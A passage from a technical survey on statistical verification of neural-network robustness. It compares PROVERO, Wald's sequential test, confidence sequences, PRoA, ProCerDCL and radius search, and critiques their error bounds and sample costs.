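(The last column uses the larger average radii for ε = 0.2.) In 4.18% of these regions, according to the paper, RegNetX misclassifies the image at the centre but labels more than 99% of its noisy neighbours correctly. This can happen because a random draw at radius 52.86 changes each of the 3,072 pixel values by about 26 levels on average. Practically no draw closely resembles the original, so the network's label for the centre is a poor guide to its labels for the rest.

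A high false pass rate could distort small percentages like these the most. If many regions had p just above 0.01, a third of them would pass, and the 4.18% could consist largely of mistakes. The looser limit of 2.2% supports a firmer conclusion. A network with 95% accuracy would misclassify 500 of the 10,000 test images, and 4.18% of their regions is about 21. If all 500 regions had p at or above 2.2%, only 0.5 of them would pass on average. So regions of this kind almost certainly exist, with at least 97.8% of the inputs labelled correctly, but we cannot tell from the experiment how many of them meet the 99% that the paper reports.

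## PROVERO: trying easier thresholds first

A fixed-size test takes almost as many draws for an obviously good region as for a borderline one. Baluta and colleagues designed PROVERO to avoid this. Before distinguishing a 10% failure rate from 10.1%, it runs small tests on values much further apart, such as 10.1% and 55%, and stops as soon as one gives a usable answer. This saves many draws when p is far from the threshold. At the settings in the published experiments, however, a region could pass only after going through every test, which takes several times as many draws as one direct test.

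### What a "yes" rules out

The user chooses a threshold θ, a margin η and an error rate δ. In the terms used so far, θ is the lower limit ε₀, θ + η is the tolerated proportion ε, and δ bounds both the false pass rate and the false rejection rate. A user who wants a very small β therefore also has to do the extra computation needed for an equally small α.

The margin η can matter more than the threshold θ. In one of their main experiments, Baluta and colleagues set θ = 0.0001 and η = 0.001, so a "yes" rules out only proportions above 0.0011, eleven times the threshold.

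### One test and its cut-off

The building block is a routine called TESTER, which compares a lower value θ₁ with a higher value θ₂. It is the Chernoff-based test that takes 19,243 draws in the running example. Write g for the gap θ₂ − θ₁, a for √(3θ₁) and b for √(2θ₂). The number of draws N and the cut-off t for the observed failure share are then

$$N = \Big(\frac{a+b}{g}\Big)^2 \ln\frac{1}{\delta}, \qquad t = \theta_1 + \frac{a}{a+b}\,g.$$

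TESTER answers yes if the failure share is at most the cut-off t, and no otherwise. The cut-off is usually closer to θ₁ when the two values are far apart, because the failure share varies less around a small value than around a large one. If θ₁ is 0, the cut-off is also 0, and TESTER becomes a zero-failure test.

The formula requires far fewer samples for easy comparisons, where the two thresholds are far apart. At δ = 0.01, distinguishing 0.1 from 0.101 takes about 4.6 million samples, while distinguishing 0.101 from 1 takes 22.

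### Halving the gap

PROVERO alternates between two kinds of test. A passing test compares a value below θ with θ, and only a "yes" ends the run. PROVERO ignores a "no" because p could be between the lower value and θ. A rejecting test compares θ + η with a higher value, and only a "no" ends the run.

The first passing test compares 0 with θ, and the first rejecting test compares θ + η with 1. If neither ends the run, PROVERO halves both gaps by moving the outer values towards the threshold, then tries again with new samples. It skips any test whose gap is no wider than η. Once both gaps are that narrow, it compares θ with θ + η and returns the answer.

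Each extra test is another chance to make a mistake, so PROVERO divides δ equally among them. It gives each test an error rate of δ/n, where

$$n = 3 + \max\Big(0,\log_2\frac{\theta}{\eta}\Big) + \max\Big(0,\log_2\frac{1-\theta-\eta}{\eta}\Big)$$

is an upper limit on the number of tests. The chance that at least one test errs is at most the sum of their separate chances, which is at most δ. The division is cheap because N grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ. With n = 13 and δ = 0.01, it makes each test 56% larger.

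### An example with p = 0.3

Baluta and colleagues illustrate the method with θ = 0.1, η = 0.001, δ = 0.01 and a region in which 30% of inputs are bad. The published formulas give these first six tests:

| Test | Values compared | Draws | Answer that ends the run | Chance of that answer at p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing | 0 and 0.1 | 152 | yes, if no draw fails | practically 0 |
| Rejecting | 0.101 and 1 | 37 | no, if 14 or more fail | 19% |
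| Passing | 0.05 and 0.1 | 2,110 | yes, if at most 7.3% fail | practically 0 |
| Rejecting | 0.101 and 0.551 | 96 | no, if 25 or more fail | 83% |
| Passing | 0.075 and 0.1 | 10,291 | yes, if at most 8.8% fail | practically 0 |
| Rejecting | 0.101 and 0.326 | 277 | no, if 54 or more fail | over 99.9% |

About a fifth of runs end after 189 draws, two thirds after 2,395, and nearly all the rest after 12,963. The average is about 3,400. Baluta and colleagues give a comparable figure, 4,246, without a breakdown. Plain estimation, their baseline, would take 55 million draws.

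Most of the draws in this example are wasted on passing tests. The second rejecting test needs only 96 draws, but it runs after a passing test that takes 2,110 and has no real chance of success. Running the tests from smallest to largest would avoid this.

If p is close to 0.1, the small tests don't help. PROVERO then runs all 18 tests, which take about 15 million draws in total, compared with 4.6 million for a single direct test.

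### The guarantee fails for some good regions

The proof relies on the Chernoff bound for failure shares that come out too high, which Baluta and colleagues print without a necessary condition. *Upper Tail Analysis of Bucket Sort and Random Tries* (2020) states the condition: this form holds only while the excess is smaller than the expected value. It credits the bound to a textbook by Mitzenmacher and Upfal, which the PROVERO paper also cites. *Probabilistic Tools for the Analysis of Randomized Optimization Heuristics* (2018) gives a version that covers both cases:

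$$\Pr\big(K \ge (1+d)\mu\big) \le e^{-\min(d^2,\,d)\,\mu/3}.$$

Here K is the number of failures, μ is its expected value, and d is the excess as a multiple of μ. When d is above 1, the exponent contains d instead of d², so the bound is much weaker.

The first rejecting test breaks the condition whenever the threshold is small. For their largest networks, Baluta and colleagues used θ = η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01. With these settings, the test compares 0.002 with 1, using 17 draws and a cut-off of 5.4%, which exceeds 0.002 by 26 times that value. For p = 0.002, the printed bound limits the chance of a wrong "no" to about 0.05%, but the corrected bound limits it only to 75%.

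A single failure in 17 draws is a share of 5.9%, so one failure is enough to reject the region. If p = 0.001, PROVERO should answer yes at least 99% of the time. But the chance of at least one failure in the first 17 draws is

$$1 - 0.999^{17} \approx 1.7\%,$$

which is already more than the 1% allowed for the whole run. The later tests raise the chance of a wrong rejection to about 2.0%, twice the stated limit.

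Choosing a smaller δ can make the excess larger relative to δ. With θ = 0.01, η = 0.001 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the first rejecting test makes 44 draws and rejects the region if six or more fail. At p = 0.01 this happens about five times in a million, which is five times the limit for the whole run. Some settings avoid the problem. With δ = 0.01, the chance of a wrong rejection at p = θ is about 0.5% for θ = 0.0001 and η = 0.001, and far lower for θ = η = 0.01.

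This error is on the cautious side, because it makes PROVERO reject good regions. The bound for shares that come out too low doesn't need this condition, so the guarantee against false passes is sound. That guarantee is also very conservative. At θ = η = 0.001, a region with p = 0.002 passes less than once in ten thousand runs, although δ allows one in a hundred.

Exact binomial cut-offs would fix the faulty tests. In the 17-draw test, requiring two failures instead of one would lower the chance of a wrong rejection at p = 0.001 from 1.7% to about 0.01%.

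### Thirty-eight networks

Baluta and colleagues ran PROVERO on 33 networks for MNIST digits, with up to about 90,000 hidden units, and on five much larger ImageNet networks with 15 to 50 million. They started with 100 images per network and kept those that the network classified correctly. They tested each digit at 11 ℓ∞ radii from 0.01 to 0.25 and each photograph at four ℓ2 radii from 2/255 to 14/255, which made 36,971 regions. (They also compared the largest passing radii with the results of attacks.)

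PROVERO finished within the time limits of 600 seconds per digit and 2,000 seconds per photograph on a Tesla V100 graphics card. Digits took 29.78 seconds on average. Fewer than 5% of the digit cases and 2% of the photograph cases ended without a yes or no. This is odd because TESTER uses the same cut-off for both answers, so by the published rule it should always give one or the other.

The results for photographs are better evidence of speed than of robustness, because the noise was very weak. VGG16, one of the five large networks, takes images with 150,528 coordinates. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as the radii suggest, a random draw at the largest radius typically changes each coordinate by 0.04 of a grey level, so rounding the pixels to whole grey levels would remove almost all of the noise.

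The worst-case verifier ERAN timed out on all five large networks. On the digit networks, it was inconclusive for more than half of the inputs at radii above 0.05, while PROVERO gave a definite answer in over 95% of the cases where ERAN had none. Baluta and colleagues used only DeepZono, the fastest of ERAN's four analyses. DeepPoly ran out of memory, and they left out the other two, which are more precise but slower.

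Whenever ERAN proved a region safe, PROVERO also passed it. If ERAN's proofs were correct, this was guaranteed, because those regions had no bad inputs to find. In the other cases, PROVERO only had to decide whether bad inputs were rarer than a set threshold, which is easier than proving there are none.

The comparison also uses worst-case tools from 2020. Ladner and colleagues report that the winner of the 2026 competition solved its VGG16 tasks and also entered a benchmark for vision transformers, a newer type of image network.

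### A network with random noise inside

Because PROVERO only needs labels, it also works on networks that ERAN cannot handle, such as those defended with PixelDP. PixelDP adds random noise inside the network and averages the output over several noise samples. It also calculates a radius within which no adversarial example should exist. Baluta and colleagues tested a PixelDP network that used 25 noise samples on 25 CIFAR-10 images, with θ, η and δ all set to 0.01.

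PROVERO returned "yes" at PixelDP's certified radius and at five times that radius. The paper describes this as fewer than 1% adversarial examples, but with these settings a "yes" only rules out proportions above 2%. The result at the larger radius also doesn't show that PixelDP's certified radius is smaller than it needs to be, because PixelDP's guarantee covers every input in the region, while PROVERO's allows some to fail.

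Each decision took 20,753 draws and about 1,500 seconds. With 25 noise samples per draw, that is more than half a million noise samples for one region.

### Fewer draws than estimation, more than a direct test

The reported savings range from 27 to 687 times, but they are measured against a weak baseline. To estimate p to within η/2, Baluta and colleagues' baseline uses a Chernoff bound that allows for any p up to 1, which takes 12 ln(1/δ)/η² draws. If the baseline used Hoeffding's inequality instead, the largest saving would fall from 687 times to about 132.

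A single TESTER call is a fairer comparison, since it answers the same yes/no question with the same settings. This table gives the calculated number of draws at δ = 0.01 for the three settings in the experiments:

| θ | η | Plain estimation | PROVERO, all tests | One direct TESTER call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.001 | 55.3 million | 83,121 | 18,996 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 55.3 million | 177,452 | 64,142 |
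| 0.01 | 0.01 | 553,000 | 20,753 | 6,415 |

A full PROVERO run takes about three to four times as many draws as the direct call, and full runs were typical. At the first setting, Baluta and colleagues report an average of 80,424 draws and a median of 83,121. The median is exactly the calculated total for a full run. The 20,753 draws for PixelDP match the total in the last row.

This happens because θ is no larger than η in any of these settings. The first passing test compares 0 with θ, so the gap between them is at most η and PROVERO skips the test. It runs no other passing tests, so a "yes" can come only from the final test. At the first setting, PROVERO must run ten rejecting tests before the final test can pass a region, and those ten use almost two thirds of the draws.

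In the second setting, the published average for VGG16 is 657,885 draws, although one run can take at most 177,452. The average probably counts the runs at all four radii together, which would make about 164,000 draws per region, or 2.6 times as many as the direct call. The running time supports this. At the reported 0.003 seconds per draw, 657,885 draws take 1,974 seconds, just under the limit of 2,000 per photograph. The reported 74-fold saving on the large networks would then be too low, because it seems to compare several PROVERO runs with a single estimate. Per region, the saving over plain estimation at this setting would be about 336-fold.

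PROVERO could still need fewer draws on average than the direct call if most regions had high failure rates, since it can reject those after a few dozen draws. At the first setting, this requires that fewer than about 23% of regions go through every test. The advantage largely disappears if the direct test stops once its answer is certain. With 18,996 draws and seven allowed failures, the direct test can reject a region at the eighth failure, which takes about 80 draws when p = 0.1.

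In the running example, PROVERO takes about 55,500 draws to pass a region, compared with 19,243 for one TESTER call and 11,036 for the exact binomial test. A better way to save draws is to run a single test and check the evidence as the draws arrive. Li and colleagues found that PROVERO used 3.6 to 4.2 times as many draws as such a test.

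## Checking the evidence as it arrives: sequential tests

A sequential test checks the failure count as draws come in and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. In the running example (ε = 0.01, ε₀ = 0.005, α = β = 0.001), the fixed-size test takes nearly 11,000 draws to pass even a region with no bad inputs, while a sequential test can pass it after 1,100 to 1,600. A sequential test needs its own stopping rules because an ordinary bound is valid for only one check.

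### Why repeated checking breaks an ordinary bound

At β = 0.001, a user may pass a region after 688 draws with no failures, after 920 draws with at most one, or after 1,119 draws with at most two. Each of these tests is valid by itself, because a region with p = 0.01 has at most a 0.001 chance of passing it.

Now suppose the user checks at all three points and stops at the first pass. A region with p = 0.01 passes the first check with probability 0.00099. To fail the first check and pass the second, it must produce exactly one failure in the first 688 draws and none in the next 232, which has probability

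$$688 \times 0.01 \times 0.99^{919} \approx 0.00067.$$

The third check adds another 0.00053, bringing the total to 0.0022. This is more than twice what the user allowed, and every further check raises it. If the checks never stopped, the region would be certain to pass eventually, although this could take an extremely large number of draws.

Voráček points out a related problem with fixed-size tests. If 100,000 draws turn out to be too few, the user can't simply draw more and test again, because the first test has already used up the whole error allowance.

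### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

Abraham Wald developed the best-known sequential test in the 1940s for quality control in manufacturing. After each draw, it compares how well the two limits explain the results so far. With K failures in n draws, the likelihood ratio is

$$\Lambda_n = \left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon_0}\right)^{K}\left(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon_0}\right)^{n-K}.$$

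The ratio starts at 1. In the running example, every failure doubles it and every correct label multiplies it by 0.99/0.995, or about 0.995. The test rejects the region when the ratio reaches 1/α = 1,000 and passes it when the ratio falls to β = 0.001.

Taking logarithms turns this into a rule about the failure count K. The test passes the region when K is at least 9.9 below 0.72% of the number of draws, and rejects it when K is at least 9.9 above. A region with no failures passes after 1,372 draws, and each failure delays the pass by about 139 draws. The test rejects a region if the first ten draws all fail.

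The average number of draws is roughly the distance to the threshold divided by the average step. At p = 0.005, the logarithm of the ratio has to fall by 6.91 and falls by an average of 0.00155 per draw, which takes about 4,460 draws. At p = 0.01, the estimate is 3,550 draws, but the true average is nearer 3,670 because the failure that triggers a rejection usually pushes the ratio well past 1,000.

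| p | Wald's test, average draws | Fixed-size test, stopped once its outcome is certain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,372 | 10,957 |
| 0.1% | 1,590 | 10,968 |
| 0.5% | 4,460 | 11,012 |
| 0.72% | 14,100 | 10,600 |
| 1% | 3,670 | 8,000 |
| 2% | 800 | 4,000 |
| 10% | 110 | 800 |
| 50% | 22 | 160 |

Wald's test saves draws almost everywhere except in the middle of the indifference zone, where the failure count tends to stay between the two lines. It has no maximum number of draws, though it ends with probability 1. A user who needs a maximum can set one and reject any region still undecided at that point. This keeps the guarantee against false passes but makes false rejections slightly more likely.

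The error bounds follow from Ville's inequality. If p = 0.005, the expected value of the next factor is 0.005 × 2 + 0.995 × (0.99/0.995) = 1, so on average the ratio neither grows nor shrinks. Such a process is called a martingale, and Ville's inequality states that a martingale that starts at 1 and never goes negative has at most a 1/c chance of ever reaching c. The ratio therefore reaches 1,000 with probability at most 0.001, however often the user checks it. If p is below 0.005, the expected factor is less than 1, and the same bound holds. The same argument applied to the inverted ratio, 1/Λ, bounds the probability of a false pass.

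Many programs use slightly different thresholds, (1 − β)/α and β/(1 − α), which Wald derived by assuming that the ratio lands exactly on a threshold. Fischer and Ramdas (2024), in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*, warn that these thresholds don't guarantee that each error rate stays within its bound, only that the two rates sum to at most α + β. In the running example the upper threshold barely changes, from 1,000 to 999, but at α = β = 0.2 one of the actual error rates could be as high as 0.25.

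The thresholds 1/α and β have the opposite fault and make the test slightly stricter than necessary. The ratio overshoots 1,000, so the real false rejection rate here is about 0.0008. Fischer and Ramdas use this slack by increasing the ratio at each step as far as the error bound allows. Their version never stops later than the conservative one. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that, with exact thresholds, no other test with the same or smaller error rates needs fewer draws on average at either limit. Their theorem does not cover values of p between the limits.

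### Planned checks with a divided error budget

A second remedy keeps the exact binomial calculation but makes each check stricter. The user plans T checks in advance and allows each one an error rate of β/T for passes and α/T for rejections. As in PROVERO, dividing the error budget this way keeps the whole test's error rates within β and α.

At each check, the user computes a Clopper–Pearson interval from the failure count. The region passes if the interval's upper end is below ε and fails if its lower end is above ε₀. If neither holds, sampling continues.

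With ten checks in the running example, each is allowed an error rate of 0.0001. To be sure of settling every case at this stricter level, the last check must come at about 16,000 draws instead of 11,036. With one check every 1,600 draws, a region passes the first check if it has at most three failures. A region with p = 0.005 takes roughly 5,600 draws on average, only a quarter more than with Wald's test, and no region takes more than 16,000.

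The budget can be divided unequally among an unlimited number of checks. Voráček gives the k-th check a share of 1/(k(k+1)). The shares 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on add up to 1, so the user can keep sampling indefinitely. If the checks come at 1, 2, 4, 8 draws and so on, a region with no failures just misses a pass at 1,024 draws and can't pass until 2,048. Voráček's experiments use a growth factor of 1.1 instead of 2, which shortens such delays.

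Clopper–Pearson intervals are also slightly too wide, because a failure count can only be a whole number. A region with p = 0.01 has a 0.24% chance of producing no failures in 600 draws, so a single check at β = 0.001 cannot pass a region on that result. Voráček's randomized version passes it with probability 0.1/0.24, or about 42%, which brings the chance of wrongly passing a region with p = 0.01 to exactly the allowed 0.1%. But two people with identical data can then reach different verdicts.

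### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each draw, that all contain the true p at once with a stated probability such as 99.9%. Since the guarantee covers every interval, the user can stop sampling at any time and for any reason.

Voráček builds one from imaginary bets. Each candidate value of p has its own game, in which a bettor starts with 1 unit and splits all their wealth between "failure" and "correct" before each draw. A winning stake on "failure" pays 1/p times its size, and a winning stake on "correct" pays 1/(1 − p) times. No strategy makes money on average if the candidate is the true value, but a good one makes a lot over many draws if the candidate is wrong. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth in the true value's game ever reaches 1,000 is at most 0.001, so the user can discard every candidate whose game reaches that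 level. The remaining candidates form an interval.

After t draws with K failures, the bettor stakes the fraction

$$q = \frac{K + 1/2}{t+1}$$

on "failure" and the rest on "correct". The added halves prevent the bettor from staking everything on one outcome and going bankrupt. Each failure multiplies the wealth by q/p, and each correct label multiplies it by (1 − q)/(1 − p). Against the candidate p = 0.5, three correct labels in a row multiply the wealth by 1, 1.5 and 1.67, for a total of 2.5. The stakes are the same in all the games, so a program needs to track only one betting history, and it finds the two ends of the interval by binary search.

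Wald's test is the special case in which the bettor always stakes 0.5% on "failure" in the game for p = 0.01, which makes the wealth exactly 1/Λ. This strategy is the fastest to win if p is 0.005, while Voráček's bettor learns p from the draws. The learning rule gives the same wealth as averaging over all fixed strategies, weighted by the Beta(½, ½) distribution, so some papers call it a mixture method.

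In the running example, learning reduces the number of draws when p is far from the expected value and increases it when p is close. A region with no failures passes after 1,093 draws, sooner than with Wald's test. At p = 0.005 the average is about 7,200 draws instead of 4,460. If the user rejects once the interval lies above ε₀, the test always ends by about 28,000 draws, because by then the interval is too narrow to contain both limits.

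Voráček tested both constructions on randomized smoothing, where the decision has the same form: whether the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label exceeds the level required for a given radius. The comparison method, by Horváth and colleagues, schedules checks after 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 draws and gives each a quarter of the error budget. On CIFAR-10 at ℓ2 radius 0.5, Horváth's method took 1,976 draws on average, compared with 635 for the divided-budget sequence and 531 for the betting sequence, all far below the usual 100,000.

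The saving depends on the network. With a retrained network, the figures at the same radius were 4,150 and 2,206. Across the 12 combinations of norm, network and radius that Voráček reports, the method of Horváth and colleagues took 1.2 to 3.7 times as many draws as the betting sequence. Voráček's method handles only yes/no outcomes, but a later paper, *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025), uses confidence sequences for values anywhere in a range, such as the gap between two class scores.

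### PRoA's stopping rule

PRoA, the method for rotations and blur, uses a confidence sequence of an older and looser kind. After n draws, Zhang and colleagues put the true failure rate within

$$w(n) = \sqrt{\frac{0.6\,\ln(\log_{1.1} n + 1) + \tfrac{1}{1.8}\ln(24/\delta)}{n}}$$

of the observed share, at all n at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. PRoA passes the input if the observed share plus w(n) is at most the limit, and rejects it if the share minus w(n) is above the limit. There is a single limit and no indifference zone, so an input close to the limit could keep the test running forever. The program therefore stops at a maximum number of draws and reports that it cannot verify the input. In one experiment with 500 images, a maximum of 10,000 draws and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, this happened 14 times.

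The rule is safe, but it uses more draws than necessary when failures are rare because, like the Hoeffding inequality it is derived from, it allows for a variance as large as a fair coin's. With a limit of 5% and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, an input with no failures passes after about 6,900 draws, whereas the betting sequence would pass it after 522. With a limit of 1% and δ = 0.001, PRoA needs about 84,800 draws without a failure, so a program that stops at 10,000 could never pass an input. *Get Global Guarantees* criticises PRoA for relying on an approximate interval that can be unsound. That criticism applies to the Agresti–Coull interval, a baseline in the PRoA paper, and not to the stopping rule above.

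Limiting the number of draws matters more for text-to-image models, because a single draw can require many generated images. *ProTIP* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) adds random typing errors to a prompt and estimates how often the altered prompt produces significantly worse images. It uses early stopping twice, first to decide whether one altered prompt counts as a failure, and then to decide how many altered prompts to try. The first decision is a statistical test that can raise false alarms, so the final bound is on the share of prompts that the test flags, which can differ from the share that really changes the images.

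*Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea to a language model's answers to one prompt, with the interval

$$\text{observed share} \pm \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2\log_2(2n)/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

As printed, this formula's guarantee doesn't hold for all n. The error allowance for the kth doubling of the sample shrinks only as 1/k, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. If p is one half, the interval is certain to exclude the true value eventually. Voráček's allowance shrinks roughly as 1/k², which is fast enough to keep the sum finite. When failures are rare, the printed interval is so wide that the flaw does no harm, but that width means a pass at 1% with δ = 0.001 takes about 52,000 draws without a failure.

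### A test that may answer "inconclusive"

ProCerDCL, by Li and colleagues, combines a sequential test with a stricter guarantee. The user sets a threshold θ, a margin η and an error rate δ. "Yes" means that p ≤ θ, and "no" means that p > θ + η. Each of these two answers is wrong with probability at most δ. The third possible answer is "inconclusive", which implies nothing about p.

In ProCerDCL, θ is the tolerated proportion ε, but in PROVERO, which tries easier thresholds first, it is the lower limit ε₀. With θ = 1% and η = 0.5%, a "yes" from ProCerDCL rules out values of p above 1%, whereas a "yes" from PROVERO rules out only values above 1.5%.

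The procedure updates an interval for p after every draw or, if the user prefers, every batch of draws. It returns "yes" once the upper end is at most θ and "no" once the lower end is above θ + η. If neither happens within a preset maximum number of draws, it returns "inconclusive". The maximum comes from PROVERO's Chernoff formula and is 22,105 draws at θ = 1%, η = 0.5% and δ = 1%.

Li and colleagues offer two kinds of interval, the Clopper–Pearson interval with the error budget divided equally among all the checks, and the Beta(½, ½) confidence sequence. If the test checks after every draw, dividing the budget gives each of the 22,105 checks an error rate of less than one in two million. The Clopper–Pearson version then needs 1,523 draws to return a "yes" for a region with no failures, while the confidence sequence needs 851. If the test checked only every 1,000 draws, the Clopper–Pearson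 version would pass the same region at its first check.

The promise does not ensure that a good region will pass, since a program that always answered "inconclusive" would satisfy it. Wald's test, by contrast, always gives a definite answer, even inside the indifference zone, where ProCerDCL treats any definite answer as an error.

Li and colleagues ran ProCerDCL in simulations, 1,000 times at each of 12 known values of p. It answered "yes" every time when p was at most θ/2, and "no" every time when p was at least twice θ + η. Near the threshold, 88% to 100% of runs were inconclusive. It made no errors in the 10,000 runs outside the zone, and only one of the 2,000 runs inside the zone gave a definite answer.

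ProCerDCL's condition for answering "no" may be stricter than necessary for a user who only wants to know whether p is below 1%. A region with p = 1.3% fails this requirement, but ProCerDCL will almost always return "inconclusive". If it instead answered "no" as soon as the lower end of the interval passed θ, the answer would be just as sound for the weaker statement p > θ, and more of these cases would be settled.

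### The saving over PROVERO

Li and colleagues compared the methods in searches for the largest passing radius, which run one test at each of several radii. They used 50 inputs for each of four combinations of network and compiler. PROVERO took 349,000 to 509,000 draws per search. ProCerDCL took 96,000 to 143,000 with Clopper–Pearson intervals and 83,000 to 130,000 with the confidence sequence. PROVERO needed 3.6 to 4.2 times as many draws as ProCerDCL, even though its guarantee is weaker.

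To compare the methods under the same promise, they built forced-decision versions, which must answer inside the zone as PROVERO does. These reserve part of the error budget for a final yes/no test at the maximum. The paper states that PROVERO uses 2.30 to 2.41 times as many draws as the forced version with the confidence sequence, but its table gives that range for the Clopper–Pearson version and a slightly better 2.36 to 2.51 times for the confidence sequence. Both forced versions keep PROVERO's series of intervals, which made the unforced test use more draws, so a forced version of the single test might use fewer.

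Hard cases still take most of the draws, with inconclusive tests accounting for 61% of them in the main version. The next table gives the average number of draws per search for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 as one setting changes at a time. The first row uses θ = 1%, η = 0.5% and δ = 1%.

| Setting changed | Draws per search | Median passing radius |
|---|---|---|
| none | 109,061 | 6.05 |
| θ = 0.5% | 199,371 | 5.80 |
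| θ = 2% | 57,582 | 6.40 |
| θ = 5% | 25,978 | 7.40 |
| η = 0.25% | 301,219 | 6.15 |
| η = 1% | 45,287 | 5.95 |
| δ = 0.1% | 148,694 | 6.05 |
| δ = 5% | 85,034 | 6.05 |

Halving η requires 2.8 times as much sampling. The maximum number of draws grows almost fourfold, but only tests near the threshold run that long. Making δ ten times stricter adds just 36%, so tightening the error rate again requires the least extra sampling.

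The main application is checking that compiled networks keep the original labels. Li and colleagues ran 840 checks at θ = 0.001, using 20 inputs for each of 21 combinations of network and dataset under two compilers. ProCerDCL accepted 817, rejected 4 and was inconclusive on 19, with a median of 13,312 draws. If p had been above 0.001 in all 840 cases, a test with δ = 1% would have accepted at most about eight on average, so chance cannot explain the 817 acceptances.

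Tests end much sooner when a network clearly fails. One compiler bug replaced smooth interpolation with nearest-neighbour interpolation and changed about 6.5% of the labels around the test images. ProCerDCL rejected the faulty version on all 30 inputs after a median of about 1,000 draws. By contrast, checks of a ResNet-18 at θ = 10⁻⁴ averaged two million draws at the full radius, where many inputs were close to the threshold, and 130,000 at half the radius, where all 50 inputs passed.

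### Which test to use

This table compares the number of draws needed to pass a region in the running example. The averages for the planned checks and the betting sequence are approximate.

| Test | No failures | Average at p = 0.5% | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed size, stopped once certain | 10,957 | 11,012 | 11,036 |
| Ten planned checks | 1,600 | 5,600 | 16,000 |
| Wald | 1,372 | 4,460 | none |
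| Betting sequence | 1,093 | 7,200 | 28,000 |
| PRoA's rule | 84,800 | 342,000 | none |

Wald's test is the best default for a yes/no decision with a meaningful ε₀, particularly when a user tests many regions and expects most of them to be clearly good or clearly bad. Its guarantee holds even if the program checks the ratio only after each batch, so a graphics processor can run 256 inputs at a time and waste at most 255 of them.

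Ten planned checks are nearly as good and easier to plan for, because the maximum number of draws is known in advance. They also need only a standard binomial function. The fixed-size test is still sensible when all the draws have to run at once on many machines, or when p is likely to fall inside the indifference zone, where Wald's test takes longer.

A confidence sequence suits users who have no good guess for ε₀, who want an interval for p as well as a verdict, or who may later extend the run. It also works well when "inconclusive" is an acceptable answer, for example when an engineer will review those cases by hand. If every case needs a yes or no, the user should decide before sampling which answer to give if the run reaches the maximum number of samples without a verdict. Rejecting undecided regions is the safe choice because it cannot add false passes.

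## Finding the largest passing radius and testing many inputs

Many users want to find the largest radius at which an input's region still passes, and to do so for every input in a test set. Both tasks require repeating the test, and each repetition adds another chance of a false pass. A search that runs 12 tests at β = 0.001 can return too large a radius with probability up to 0.012. Keeping that probability within 0.001 for the whole search takes about 27% more draws per test.

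### Binary search over the radius

EWRE, the search tool of Huang and colleagues, starts with a lower radius of 0 and an upper radius R set by the user. It repeatedly tests the radius halfway between them, which replaces the lower radius if it passes and the upper radius if it is rejected. The search stops when the two are close enough and returns the lower one. If R is 100 and the region passes up to radius 30, the search tests 50, 25, 37.5, 31.25, 28.1 and so on.

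The paper misprints the halfway point as half the difference of the two ends instead of half their sum. In this example, after radius 25 passes, the printed formula would test 12.5, which also passes and becomes the new lower end. The tested radii would then settle near 16.7 while the upper end stayed at 50, so the search would never finish. The program must have used the sum, because the printed formula could not have returned the published radii.

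Halving a range of 255 grey levels twelve times narrows it to 0.06 grey levels. Stepping through the same range 0.06 at a time could take 4,096 tests. The published running times are consistent with about twelve decisions per search: across nine networks and four values of ε, a search took 9.5 to 13.2 times as long as a single decision, except in one case where rounding distorts the ratio.

The last few halvings give the radius more digits but add little information. For the car photograph, the published radii are 26.22 at ε = 0.001 and 29.59 at ε = 0.01, and interpolation puts p = 0.005 near radius 28.6. Between 28.6 and 29.6, p is in the indifference zone, so where the search ends depends partly on chance. Li and colleagues saw this effect when they repeated searches on 20 images of digits with ten random seeds. Their search had a resolution of 0.1, but the radius for a single image varied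 by a median of 0.30 and a maximum of 1.40.

### When a larger region has fewer failures

Binary search assumes that p grows with the radius. Huang and colleagues write that this is usually true, though nobody has rigorously proved it. It can't be proved in general, because there are counterexamples. It does hold if, along every straight line outward from x\*, the label stays wrong once it becomes wrong.

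Li and colleagues give a counterexample with a single input coordinate. The original input is 0, and the network mislabels only inputs at a distance between 1 and 2. At radius 2, half of the region is mislabeled, but at radius 20 only 5% is. With ε = 0.01, R = 256 and a test that is always correct, EWRE first tries radius 128, where 0.78% of the region is mislabeled. This is below ε, so radius 128 passes, as does every larger radius EWRE tries, and it returns almost 256.

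ProCerDCL searches upward from radius 0, which must pass the test. It then tries 0.1 and keeps doubling the radius until a test does not pass or the radius reaches a preset cap. It then bisects between the last two radii. In the counterexample, the test passes at 0.8 and fails at 1.6, and the search ends at 1.0. Starting small makes the search more likely to detect the first bad band, although doubling can still skip a narrow one.

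Neither answer is wrong, since p is below 1% in both regions. But passing at radius 256 does not imply passing at every smaller radius. Li and colleagues therefore report only the largest *tested* radius that passed and claim nothing about the radii in between.

This caution matters more in high dimensions. For a digit image with 784 pixels, a ball with 99% of the original radius contains only 0.04% of the original volume. Even if the network mislabeled every input in the smaller ball, the larger one could still pass at ε = 0.01. A pass applies only to the noise strength tested, so the user needs the growth assumption, or another test, to draw conclusions about weaker noise.

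Around a misclassified input, the assumption usually fails even at the smallest radii. Suppose the lamp sensor reads 110 and the classifier mislabels readings within 0.08 of 110 as well as those below 100. Then p is 100% at tiny radii, falls to 0.8% at radius 10, and rises again beyond it. At ε = 0.01, only radii between 8 and about 10.04 should pass. With R = 20, the search tests radius 10 first and ends near 10.04. With R = 100, it tests 50, 25, 12.5, 6.25 and ever smaller radii, all of which fail, and it returns 0.

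For this reason, Huang and colleagues do not use EWRE on misclassified inputs. They mention gradually lowering the radius from its maximum, but consider this too slow and recommend choosing the radius in advance based on the application's requirements.

### Every test in a search can err

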